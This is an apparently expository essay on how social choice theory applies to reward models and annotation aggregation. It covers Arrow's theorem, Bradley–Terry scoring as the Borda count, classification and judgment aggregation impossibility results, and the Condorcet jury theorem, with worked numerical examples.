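Once a builder gives up independence, many rules are available, and different rules can rank different answers first. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, the Borda count gives C-B-A. A runoff eliminates C and gives A-B-C. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, gives B-C-A.

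*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a partial remedy by Procaccia and colleagues. The remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so that adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the scores. Developers have to choose a measure of similarity. The guarantee also assumes that people are almost evenly split between near-duplicates, so it doesn't cover a padded answer that everyone likes less than the original.

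### Why a score for each answer imposes a ranking

The scoring model that chatbot developers fit to annotators' comparisons is called a *reward model*. The standard Bradley–Terry method converts its scores into predicted choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of zero predicts an even split, and a difference of log 2, about 0.69, predicts that two thirds of people will choose the answer with the higher score.

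Scores impose transitivity, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a three-way cycle like the one above to show how this conflicts with majority preferences. To match all three two-thirds majorities, A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These differences add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. If the developers have equal amounts of data on each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

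*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair is tied, a set of scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

### Borda count in reward models

Even without a cycle, the fitted scores can disagree with a majority, because they follow the Borda count, as the comparison of rules mentioned. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for the Bradley–Terry fit under three conditions:

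- The developers have unlimited data.
- They choose the pairs to compare uniformly at random.
- The model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores of other answers.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the answer's win rate in the data. If the predicted rate were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. Because the predicted rate rises with the score, ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by how often they beat a random alternative, which is the order of the Borda count.

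Reward models can therefore violate independence in the same way. If we fit Bradley–Terry scores to the seven annotators' preferences over A, B and the padded C, the model predicts that 61% of people will choose B over A, although only three of the seven (43%) did.

Developers can change the rule by changing the labels before fitting the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many projects replace each pair's votes with the majority choice. Under the same ideal conditions, the model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win, which is Copeland's rule. A beats both B and C by 4–3, so A ranks first again. Keeping only the majority choice discards the size of each majority, so a 4–3 preference counts as much as a unanimous one.

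Neither version measures how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. Including the information would barely inconvenience those users, but it may determine whether a poorer student can afford college. The researchers prove that no method can always rank answers by their average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

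### When reward models override unanimous preferences

Real reward models calculate each answer's score from the answer's features, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum, with their own weights. Ge and colleagues prove that for a wide class of standard training objectives, including Bradley–Terry, the best fit can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. It can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle and some weighted sum could match them.

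A small example, similar to theirs, has three annotators and four answers with two features each:

| Answer | Features | Score for annotators 1 and 2 (weights 1 and 2) | Score for annotator 3 (weights −1 and 0) | Bradley–Terry fit (weights 0.33 and 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

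All three annotators prefer D to C, but the reward model scores C higher. The annotators disagree about every other pair, and the answers in those pairs differ much more in their features. The fitted weights suit the disputed pairs because ranking C above D adds almost nothing to the loss.

Replacing votes with majority choices doesn't solve this. Ge and colleagues show that the fit then follows a majority ranking when one exists and a weighted sum can produce it, but that every weighted-sum rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. They construct another rule that follows the majority ranking under the same conditions and never overrides a unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that a weighted sum can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with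 the most pairwise majority wins. The rule still violates independence, and developers must know or estimate the majority preference for every pair.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a more flexible model does not guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. For weighted sums, the paper shows that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers in a pair always differ by the same amount. Even then, the fit can contradict a majority ranking.

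Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that large panels of people seldom agree unanimously, so they treat written principles as the voters. In that setting, violating unanimity means that a less helpful and more toxic answer can get the higher score, which is more worrying than the tiny reversal between C and D.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far the scores must depart from a weighted sum to satisfy unanimity and follow the majorities. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. New answers have no corrections, so a deployed model can use only the weighted sum. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes mistakes in the weighted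 sum. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a standard Bradley–Terry fit.

Dong and colleagues find that adding features to a model can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. A model with few features treats many answers as identical, so it can't fit people's preferences between them. More features let it distinguish the answers but also expose more sets of preferences that no scores can fit. In experiments with jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, the first kind of error fell and the second rose as the researchers added detail. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

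### Arrow's theorem and democratic alignment

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a chatbot through human feedback while treating all raters equally. Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's related theorem about individual rights to argue that a single model can't respect everyone's private values. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

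The conclusion about equal treatment doesn't follow. The Borda count treats all annotators alike, and so do Copeland's rule and ranked pairs. What they lack is independence. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule has all the listed properties, which leaves many rules that are democratic in any ordinary sense. (If Mishra means only that several such rules exist and disagree, that is correct, but it doesn't require Arrow's theorem.)

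In Mishra's example, 30% of people rank three outputs 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-3-1, and 25% rank them 3-1-2. Mishra gives output 2 as the choice under majority rule, but 55% prefer output 1 to it. The majorities form a cycle, so the winner depends on the rule the developers use to resolve it. This is a good reason to publish the rule, whether or not the rest of Mishra's argument holds.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against inferring from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable. They also list differences between elections and reward learning:

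| | Election | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | A practically unlimited range of prompts and answers |
| People | A fixed set of voters | A sample that may not represent the population |
| Input | Often a full ranking from each voter | Comparisons of a few answers from each person |
| Output | One or more winners | A score for any answer, including new ones |

Because of these differences, properties designed for elections may not suit reward models, so violating one isn't necessarily a defect. But independence matters more when the options are unlimited. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a developer decides which answers people compare and can change the outcome by sampling different ones. The theorem still applies to any three answers that several people compare.

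Conitzer and colleagues take the more constructive view that social choice theory can help developers choose among the remaining rules. They conclude that combining rankings without giving anyone dictatorial or veto powers requires weakening independence. Developers then have to decide which other options may influence a comparison, and how.

### How often cycles occur

If cycles were very rare, developers could settle most pairs by majority vote and seldom run into Arrow's problem. When three annotators each rank three answers at random, their majority votes form a cycle 5.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues get about 6% in a simulation that instead draws each ranking's share of the population at random.

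With more answers, cycles become much more likely. Liu and colleagues prove that for three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds if all rankings are equally likely, and also if some answers are more popular than others, provided that the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about growing numbers of annotators, but what grows in the theorem is the number of answers.)

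These results are about random rankings, and real annotators agree much more when one answer is correct and another is nonsense. A developer who wants only the best answer can also sometimes ignore a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. Under their random models, however, the chance that any answer beats all the others also falls towards zero as answers are added.

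There is much less evidence from real data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes human preferences as often intransitive. When annotators' labels form a cycle that contradicts a model trained on human-verified data, the developers correct those labels or give them less weight. This makes sense if the cycle comes from carelessness, but correcting the labels erases a real disagreement if the cycle comes from people whose preferences are each consistent but differ from one another.

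*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. But the "voters" are performance measures such as accuracy and running time, which conflict in ways that human readers may not. The criterion is also easy to meet, because a subject counts if any three of six measures produce a cycle among any three models. Dong and colleagues' experiments do use human preferences, but they measure misfit, which can occur without a cycle. For example, if 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C, there is no cycle, yet no Bradley–Terry scores match all three figures.

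Estimating a reliable rate for human comparisons of chatbot answers would require several people to compare every pair among the same three answers, for many prompts. Reward-learning datasets rarely have this structure because each person typically compares only a few answers.

### Ways out and their costs

Opinions are **single-peaked** when the answers lie on a line, say from most cautious to most forthcoming, and each annotator has a favourite point and likes answers less the further they are from it. With an odd number of annotators, pairwise majorities then always form a ranking, and the median annotator's favourite answer comes first. With three answers, this holds as long as nobody ranks the middle one last. The cycle at the start of this section breaks that condition because each answer is some annotator's last choice.

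The drawback is that this depends on the annotators, not on the rule. Some people may like a half-answer less than either a full answer or a plain refusal. Answers also differ in accuracy, tone and length, so a single line may not describe them. Builders can check whether existing rankings fit the pattern, but they can't guarantee that the next batch will.

If annotators score each answer from 0 to 100, the builders can rank answers by their average scores. The order of A and B then depends only on the ratings of A and B, and the result is always a ranking. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because this rule uses more than each person's ranking of the answers. Ratings could also reflect how much the Pell Grant information matters to the students who need it.

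Averaging ratings requires a number to mean the same thing to every annotator. Suppose two annotators rate A 60 and B 50, while a third rates A 10 and B 90. B wins with an average of 63 to A's 43, although two of the three prefer A. This result is right if B really matters that much more to the third annotator, but wrong if that person just uses extreme numbers. Independence also fails in practice if people change their ratings of A and B after seeing C.

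Comparisons can reveal some of this information if developers collect more than one from each person. With only one comparison each, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites studies in which two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart, given certain assumptions about how people's preferences depend on features of the answers.

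Developers usually **give up independence**, and those who fit a Bradley–Terry model do so whether they mean to or not. This does little harm when the answers have a correct order and the developers have a credible model of annotators' mistakes, because other comparisons then provide evidence about that order. It does more harm when the rankings express values. Developers can limit the harm by fixing the set of answers before they see any votes, merging near-duplicates, and recording how they sampled the answers.

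A rule can return several tied answers instead of a ranking. For example, it could put A above B when all the annotators prefer A, and call every other pair a tie. This rule treats all annotators equally and satisfies unanimity and independence. Its strict preferences never form a cycle, but its ties don't fit into a ranking, because A may tie with B, and B with C, while A is above C. The rule also gives every annotator a veto, so a large panel would leave almost all pairs tied.

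**Lotteries.** A rule can also return probabilities, as a *maximal lottery* does. It chooses an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other answer or lottery would beat it on average in a majority comparison. For the three-annotator cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third. For Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, it gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C 1/11, although C wins under the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The training method *Nash learning from human feedback* aims for the same result by having a model compete against versions of itself to produce the answers people prefer.

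Lotteries don't necessarily protect minorities. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the maximal lottery always chooses it. When there is no such winner, users who ask the same question can get different answers, which may be acceptable for a question of taste but not for medical advice. In a dataset that needs one label per item, drawing the label at random also adds noise, as does breaking ties at random.

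Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep a distribution of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced this rate to 13%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Using the low end gives more weight to whichever criterion an answer does worst on. That suits a safety filter, but on a question where people have opposing values, it would favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

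## Impossibility results for categories and linked questions

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and most annotators never rank anything. They give each comment a label, and the plurality rule settles each comment separately. This meets the closest equivalents of Arrow's conditions. If everyone gives a comment the same label, that label wins. Labels on other comments make no difference, and nobody is a dictator. (All this remains true if the builders break ties by a fixed order of the labels.)

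Plurality avoids Arrow's problem because any combination of labels is a valid result. If annotators label 1,000 comments toxic or acceptable, no combination of those labels is contradictory. *Judgment Aggregation and Collective Annotation* (Endriss, 2016) therefore describes annotation as unconstrained. Rankings are constrained. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) shows this by turning a ranking of three options into three yes-or-no questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is A better than C? Only six of the eight possible sets of answers describe a ranking, and the other two are cycles.

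The same kind of impossibility can arise when a project excludes some combinations of labels, for example by requiring annotators to use every category or by asking questions whose answers depend on one another.

### When every category must be used

Suppose a guideline tells annotators that at least one of four comments violates the policy and at least one does not. Three annotators each find one violation, but they choose different comments:

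| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | violating | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Annotator 2 | acceptable | violating | acceptable | acceptable |
| Annotator 3 | acceptable | acceptable | violating | acceptable |
| Majority | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

Every annotator followed the guideline, but the majority labels break it. The builders could instead label a comment "violating" if at least one annotator does. This rule works here but fails if annotator 1 marks comments 1 and 2 as violating, annotator 2 marks comment 3 and annotator 3 marks comment 4, because then no comment is labeled acceptable.

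Only a dictatorship can settle each comment separately, follow unanimous labels and always use both categories. In the table, a rule that meets these conditions must label comment 4 acceptable, so it must label at least one of the others violating. If that is comment 1, annotator 1 has overruled the other two.

Next, take any two comments to which every annotator gives opposite labels. If everyone calls the other two comments acceptable, the combined result must label at least one of the pair violating. If everyone calls the other two violating, it must label at least one of the pair acceptable. The labels on the other two comments can't affect the results for the pair, so the two comments in the pair always get opposite results. Applying this to several pairs shows that the same votes give the same result on every comment, and that reversing all the votes reverses the result. Annotator 1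 can therefore overrule the other two annotators on any comment, with either label.

Suppose annotator 3 could overrule annotators 1 and 2 on some comment. Then annotator 3 could do so on any comment. Now suppose only annotator 1 calls comment 1 violating, only annotator 3 calls comment 2 violating, and everybody calls comments 3 and 4 violating. Each annotator has used both labels, yet all four comments come out violating. So annotator 3 can't overrule the other two, and by the same argument neither can annotator 2, which means annotator 1 decides every label.

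Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, considered three or more categories and at least as many items as categories. They proved that if every annotator's classification and the collective one must put at least one item in each category, then every rule that satisfies unanimity and item independence is a dictatorship. Kasher and Rubinstein proved a version for two categories in 1997. Maniquet and Mongin's example is a panel of astronomers who sort distant objects into stars, exoplanets, brown dwarfs and a remaining group. If there are enough objects, neither the astronomers nor their chair will leave a category empty.

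Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues (2023), in *Classification aggregation without unanimity*, showed that this result barely depends on unanimity. They assumed only that any item can be placed in any category under some profile. With more items than categories, the rule must still follow one annotator, except that it may rename the categories, such as by calling "acceptable" whatever that annotator calls "violating". Their result also covers two categories.

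The only exception is the case of two items and two categories. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is an example, because one answer goes into "better" and the other into "worse". With an odd number of annotators, the majority always puts one answer in each category.

Maniquet and Mongin also cite a matching result for the opposite restriction, under which no category may contain more than one item. Suppose three annotators must each give three answers different scores from 1 to 5, and their scores are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The median score of every answer is 2, which violates the restriction. Again, only a dictatorship can settle each item separately, always obey the restriction and assign only scores that at least one annotator gave.

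### Even-handed rules without item independence

A rule that uses the whole dataset doesn't need a dictator, but it may still be unable to treat all annotators alike and all items alike. In *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation*, Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues studied rules that return exactly one classification and always fill every category. When there are as many items as categories, an anonymous rule that also treats items alike exists if and only if no prime up to the number of items divides the number of annotators. The same condition applies to collective rankings, because putting one item in each of several ordered categories amounts to ranking the items.

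With more items than categories, and at least three categories, no such rule exists if the number of annotators has a divisor between 2 and the number of items. Every number divides itself, so this excludes any panel of two or more annotators that isn't larger than the number of items. For example, three annotators may label 1,000 comments as follows:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comments 4 to 1,000 |
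|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | insult | threat | spam | spam |
| Annotator 2 | threat | spam | insult | spam |
| Annotator 3 | spam | insult | threat | spam |

If we rename comments 1, 2 and 3 as comments 2, 3 and 1, respectively, we get the same three rows in a different order. An even-handed rule must therefore give these three comments the same label. It must also give comments 4 to 1,000 one shared label, so it can use at most two of the three labels.

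Treating categories even-handedly causes problems less often. Cailloux and colleagues show that, with at least three categories and more items than categories, no anonymous rule can do this when the number of annotators is divisible by any whole number from 2 up to one less than the number of categories. With three categories, this excludes every panel with an even number of annotators.

These results require a rule to work for every profile, however unlikely. The table above would probably not appear in a real dataset of 1,000 comments.

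### When a category may occasionally be empty

Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, considers rules that fill every category almost always. In the model, each annotator independently draws a classification at random. Every classification that uses all the categories is possible, and no category has an advantage. The rule settles each item separately and doesn't give any item nearly the same label every time. (Without this last condition, a rule could fill the categories by always calling comment 1 violating and comment 2 acceptable.)

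Filmus proves that if such a rule leaves a category empty rarely enough, it must be close to a dictatorship. Apart from a possible renaming of the categories, the collective label for each item nearly always matches one particular annotator's. The threshold for "rarely enough" depends on the numbers of items and categories but not on the number of annotators, so hiring more people doesn't help.

The number of items matters because a long list seldom leaves a category empty by chance. Here is how often majority rule does so when three annotators label comments violating or acceptable, and all classifications that use both labels are equally likely:

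| Comments | Chance that majority rule leaves a category empty |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0.16% |
| 20 | 0.0002% |

Majority rule is far from a dictatorship, since each annotator disagrees with about a quarter of the results. The failure rate below which Filmus's theorem applies must therefore be lower than the figures in the table. For 20 comments, this threshold is less than two in a million. The theorem would affect a project with thousands of comments only if the project required a failure rate very close to zero.

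But a large dataset can still lose a rare category simply because too few annotators mark the same items. Suppose that each of three annotators marks ten of 1,000 comments as threats and that their choices overlap no more than chance would predict. There is then about a 74% chance that no comment gets two votes, in which case the majority labels contain no threats. Real annotators usually agree more than this, but a builder who needs examples of a rare category should check whether majority voting has removed it.

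### Allowing several collective labels

The collective result can also give an item more than one label, even if each annotator gives only one. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* shows that this makes non-dictatorial rules possible. The simplest such rule gives each item every label that any annotator chose for it. In the example with four comments, this rule labels comments 1, 2 and 3 as both violating and acceptable. Every category contains at least one comment because the result includes each annotator's full classification.

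The paper studies rules that settle each item separately and accept a label only if somebody chose it. It also requires responsibility, which means that for every accepted label, at least one annotator who chose it could have secured it alone, whatever the others answered. Under any rule that meets these conditions, each pair of item and label has a fixed group of annotators, and the item gets the label exactly when someone in that group chooses it. If the rule is also anonymous, every group includes all the annotators, so the rule accepts every label that anyone chose.

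Responsibility makes sense in the paper's main example, where residents sort proposals for public projects. An urban-greening project can belong under both "biodiversity" and "climate", and it is useful to know who can justify each listing. The condition suits crowdsourced labels much less well, because one careless answer is enough to add a label. But requiring more votes can leave items without a label. In another of the paper's examples, two people sort four proposals into three categories and agree on only one proposal. If a label needs both votes, the other three proposals get no category and two categories stay empty.

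Giving an item multiple labels also requires categories that can overlap. A comment can be both an insult and a threat, but labeling it both violating and acceptable only records that the annotators disagreed. A soft label records disagreement better because it keeps the proportion of annotators who chose each category.

### Linked questions

Suppose a policy defines hate speech as a comment that targets a protected group and demeans it. Annotator 1 says a comment meets both parts of the definition, annotator 2 only the first, and annotator 3 only the second. As in the earlier harassment example, each part gets a majority of yes votes, but two of the three annotators conclude that the comment is not hate speech.

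List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that other rules have the same problem. Their theorem applies when two or more people judge at least two separate statements, the combination "both are true", and its negation. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every profile in which each person's judgements are complete and consistent.
- It is anonymous.
- It is *systematic*, meaning that two statements with the same supporters always get the same collective answer, whatever the statements are about.
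- Its results are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

Endriss gives a short proof that applies to the hate-speech example. The statements "it targets a protected group", "it demeans the group" and "it is not hate speech" have two supporters each, so an anonymous and systematic rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the comment would then be hate speech without targeting a protected group or demeaning it. The three statements can have equal support with any odd number of annotators from three upwards. With an even number, an equal split on a single question is enough, because a statement and its negation then have the same support.

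Changing the majority threshold doesn't solve the problem. For example, if a statement needs all three votes, the panel accepts neither "it targets a protected group" nor the opposite, so the result is incomplete.

Systematicity is a strong condition because it requires the rule to treat "yes" and "no" alike and every question alike. Dokow and Holzman require only that the rule settle each question separately and follow unanimous answers. They prove that these requirements force a dictatorship exactly when the links between the questions meet two conditions. First, a chain of deductions must lead from any answer on any question to every other answer, and each step may use further answers as assumptions. Second, the links must not consist entirely of requirements that certain sets of questions have an odd or an even number of yeses. Rankings of three or more options meet both conditions.

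The hate-speech policy fails the first one because a "no" to either part forces a "no" to the verdict, but no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes". This leaves some rules without a dictator. Under these rules, which Filmus describes, the collective answer to each question is "yes" only if everyone in a fixed group says yes. The group can include all the annotators, which makes the rule anonymous but gives each of them a veto. If five annotators independently recognize each part 70% of the time, they would correctly identify less than 3% of hate speech under this rule.

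The second condition fails if annotators judge whether each of two comments supports a strike and whether the two take the same side. The rules that avoid a dictatorship are even less useful here, because they return "yes" when an odd number of people in a fixed group say yes. In a group of three, one "yes" vote gives "yes", but two give "no".

Questions about whether items belong together are linked too. Suppose three annotators compare news reports A, B and C. The first annotator says that only A and B describe the same event, the second says that only B and C do, and the third says that all three do. The majority matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, which is inconsistent. Filmus cites an older result by Fishburn and Rubinstein that again leaves only rules with vetoes, apart from rules that ignore the annotators. Under a rule with vetoes, two reports count as describing the same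 event only if everyone in a fixed group says they do.

### Combining the parts or the verdicts

Most projects can avoid the contradiction by giving some questions priority. List and Pettit describe two ways to do this. A *premise-driven* procedure takes a majority vote on each part and derives the verdict from the results. A *conclusion-driven* procedure takes a majority vote only on the verdict. In the hate-speech example, the premise-driven procedure gives "hate speech" and the conclusion-driven procedure gives "not hate speech".

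If the policy has a correct application to each comment, we can compare how often the two procedures find it. Suppose that each annotator judges each part correctly 70% of the time, independently of the other part and the other annotators, and then derives the verdict. The table gives the chance of a correct collective verdict:

| The comment | 3 annotators, parts | 3 annotators, verdict | 25 annotators, parts | 25 annotators, verdict |
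|---|---|---|---|---|
| meets both parts of the definition | 61.5% | 48.5% | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| meets one part | 83.1% | 88.6% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| meets neither part | 95.3% | 97.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Voting on the parts finds more hate speech, while voting on the verdict raises fewer false alarms. An annotator who is right about each part 70% of the time gets both parts right, and so recognizes hate speech, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Because this is below one half, a panel that votes on the verdict gets slightly worse at recognizing hate speech as it grows. A larger panel would do better only if annotators were right about each part more than 71% of the time. Voting on the parts combines one annotator's correct answer about the target with another's about the demeaning content.

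With three annotators, the better procedure depends on how common hate speech is. If all the other comments meet only one part of the definition, voting on the parts is more accurate overall when hate speech makes up more than 30% of comments. If the others meet neither part, the threshold falls to about 16%. Hate speech is much rarer than that on an ordinary forum, so voting on the verdict makes fewer errors there. The builders may still prefer to vote on the parts if missing hate speech does much more harm than flagging an acceptable comment. With 25 annotators, voting on the parts is more accurate overall even when only 4% of comments are hate speech.

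The advantage reverses when a policy joins its parts with "or". If a policy bans comments that contain a threat or a slur, an annotator has to be right about both parts to clear an innocent comment. Voting on the parts clears more innocent comments, while voting on the verdict catches more violations.

The comparison also depends on how annotators make mistakes. If anyone who misreads a comment gets both parts wrong, and everyone else gets both right, the two procedures always agree. Some annotators may also judge the verdict directly instead of deriving it. An experienced moderator might recognize hate speech reliably but struggle to say which part of a badly written definition applies. The verdicts may then be better evidence than the answers about the parts.

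When there is no correct answer, we can't choose between the procedures by their accuracy. In an example from List and Pettit, employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three conditions for doing so, but every employee rejects the sacrifice. The same can happen if the hate-speech policy adds a third part, such as that the author endorses the message. If each of three annotators rejects a different part, every part has a 2–1 majority, and the premise-driven procedure labels the comment hate speech although all three say it isn't. That result is hard to defend if the dataset is supposed to represent the annotators' verdicts, but easier to defend if the platform has promised to apply its published definition and give reasons for each decision.

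Endriss mentions another option, a version of Kemeny's rule that picks the consistent set of answers that contradicts the fewest individual answers. In the original two-part example, this rule produces a three-way tie, because a verdict of "hate speech", accepting only the first part, and accepting only the second part each contradict four of the nine answers.

### What a guideline can change

A project can usually avoid the problem with categories by telling annotators to judge each comment separately and not to assume that every label must appear. If the dataset needs examples of every category, the project can collect more comments until it has them. If the set of comments is fixed, it can send the comments with the most votes for the missing label to another annotator. This breaks item independence, but only for a few comments.

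When the categories overlap, the guideline can let annotators choose every label that applies. The builders can then take separate majority votes on "is it an insult?" and "is it a threat?". This works only if the guideline allows a comment to have neither label, because otherwise the answers constrain each other again.

For linked questions, the simplest change is to collect answers to the parts and calculate the verdict, or to collect only the verdict. The builders should choose before they see the labels, because afterwards they could pick the procedure that gives the result they prefer. For the same reason, projects that settle questions one at a time and treat earlier answers as binding should fix the order of the questions in advance. In the hate-speech example, a panel that votes on both parts first must call the comment hate speech. If it votes first on the first part and the verdict,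 it must conclude that the comment doesn't demean anyone.

A clearer guideline may also make contradictions less common. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting is consistent when the judgements have unidimensional alignment. This means the annotators can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of annotators, the majority's answers are then the middle annotator's. The condition holds if annotators differ only in how strict they are. It fails in the hate-speech example, where one annotator has doubts about the target and another about the demeaning content. Definitions and worked examples for each part might reduce such differences, but no guideline can guarantee to remove them.

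Collecting both the parts and the verdict can still be useful as a check. With three annotators who are right about each part 70% of the time, the two procedures disagree on 13% of hate speech, about 6% of comments that meet only one part, and about 2% of those that meet neither. A project could send the comments on which the procedures disagree to a reviewer and publish both sets of answers.

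## The Condorcet jury theorem and its premises

The hate-speech calculations assumed that annotators judge independently and are each right about a part of the definition 70% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem shows what assumptions like these imply for a single question with two possible labels, one of them correct. It has two premises:

- Competence: every annotator gives the correct label with the same probability p, which is above one half, whichever label is correct.
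- Independence: once we know the correct label, one annotator's answer tells us nothing about another's.

Under these premises, the majority label becomes more likely to be correct each time two annotators join an odd-sized panel, and its probability of being correct approaches 1 as the panel grows without limit.

For an odd number of annotators n, the probability that the majority is correct is

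P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of annotators who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With three annotators at competence 0.7, this gives 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

| Annotators | Majority correct at competence 0.7 | Majority correct at competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
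| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2.1% |

At competence 0.4 the theorem works in reverse, and a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

### Why larger panels do better

Suppose two annotators join a panel of three. They can change the result only if the first three voted 2–1 and both newcomers side with the minority. If each annotator has competence p, the newcomers overturn a correct majority with probability 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − p)² and a wrong one with probability 3p(1 − p)² × p². The second probability minus the first is 3p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. At p = 0.7 the difference is 0.053, which raises the panel's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%. The same argument works for any odd panel, with a different coefficient and exponents.

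The second part of the theorem follows from the law of large numbers. As the panel grows, the share of annotators who are right settles near p. At competence 0.7, the majority is wrong only if that share falls 20 points below p, which almost never happens in a large panel. The panel size needed depends heavily on p. A majority vote reaches 95% accuracy with about 15 annotators at competence 0.7, 270 at 0.55 and 6,800 at 0.51. This convergence therefore doesn't help a project with five barely competent annotators per item.

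Adding a fourth annotator to a panel of three does not improve accuracy if a fair coin settles ties. The fourth label matters only when it turns a 2–1 vote into 2–2, and the coin then reverses the original result half the time. Correct and wrong majorities are equally likely to be reversed this way, each with probability 3p²(1 − p)²/2 at competence p. Four annotators are therefore as accurate as three (78.4% at competence 0.7), and two are as accurate as one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general result that an even-sized panel is always as accurate as the odd-sized panel with one fewer member. Paying for an even-numbered annotator is worthwhile only if the project has a better way to handle ties than tossing a coin.

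### Competence on each label

Annotators can be right nearly all the time and still fail the competence premise. Suppose 1% of comments are threats, and each annotator correctly labels 40% of the threats and 99% of the other comments. Each annotator labels 98.4% of all comments correctly. But competence on the threats is 0.4, so the right-hand column of the table applies. Three annotators voting by majority find 35% of the threats, five find 32%, and 101 find 2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general problem with highly specific alternatives, which people often fail to recognize even when they are true.

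*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves a jury theorem with a separate competence requirement for each label. The condition in effect guarantees that the annotators' average competence on each label stays above one half. For example, it holds for threats if 60% of annotators recognize at least 80% of them and the rest recognize at least 10%, because the average is then at least 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If the condition holds for every label, a large enough panel recovers even very rare labels, and each label's share of the majority results approaches its true share.

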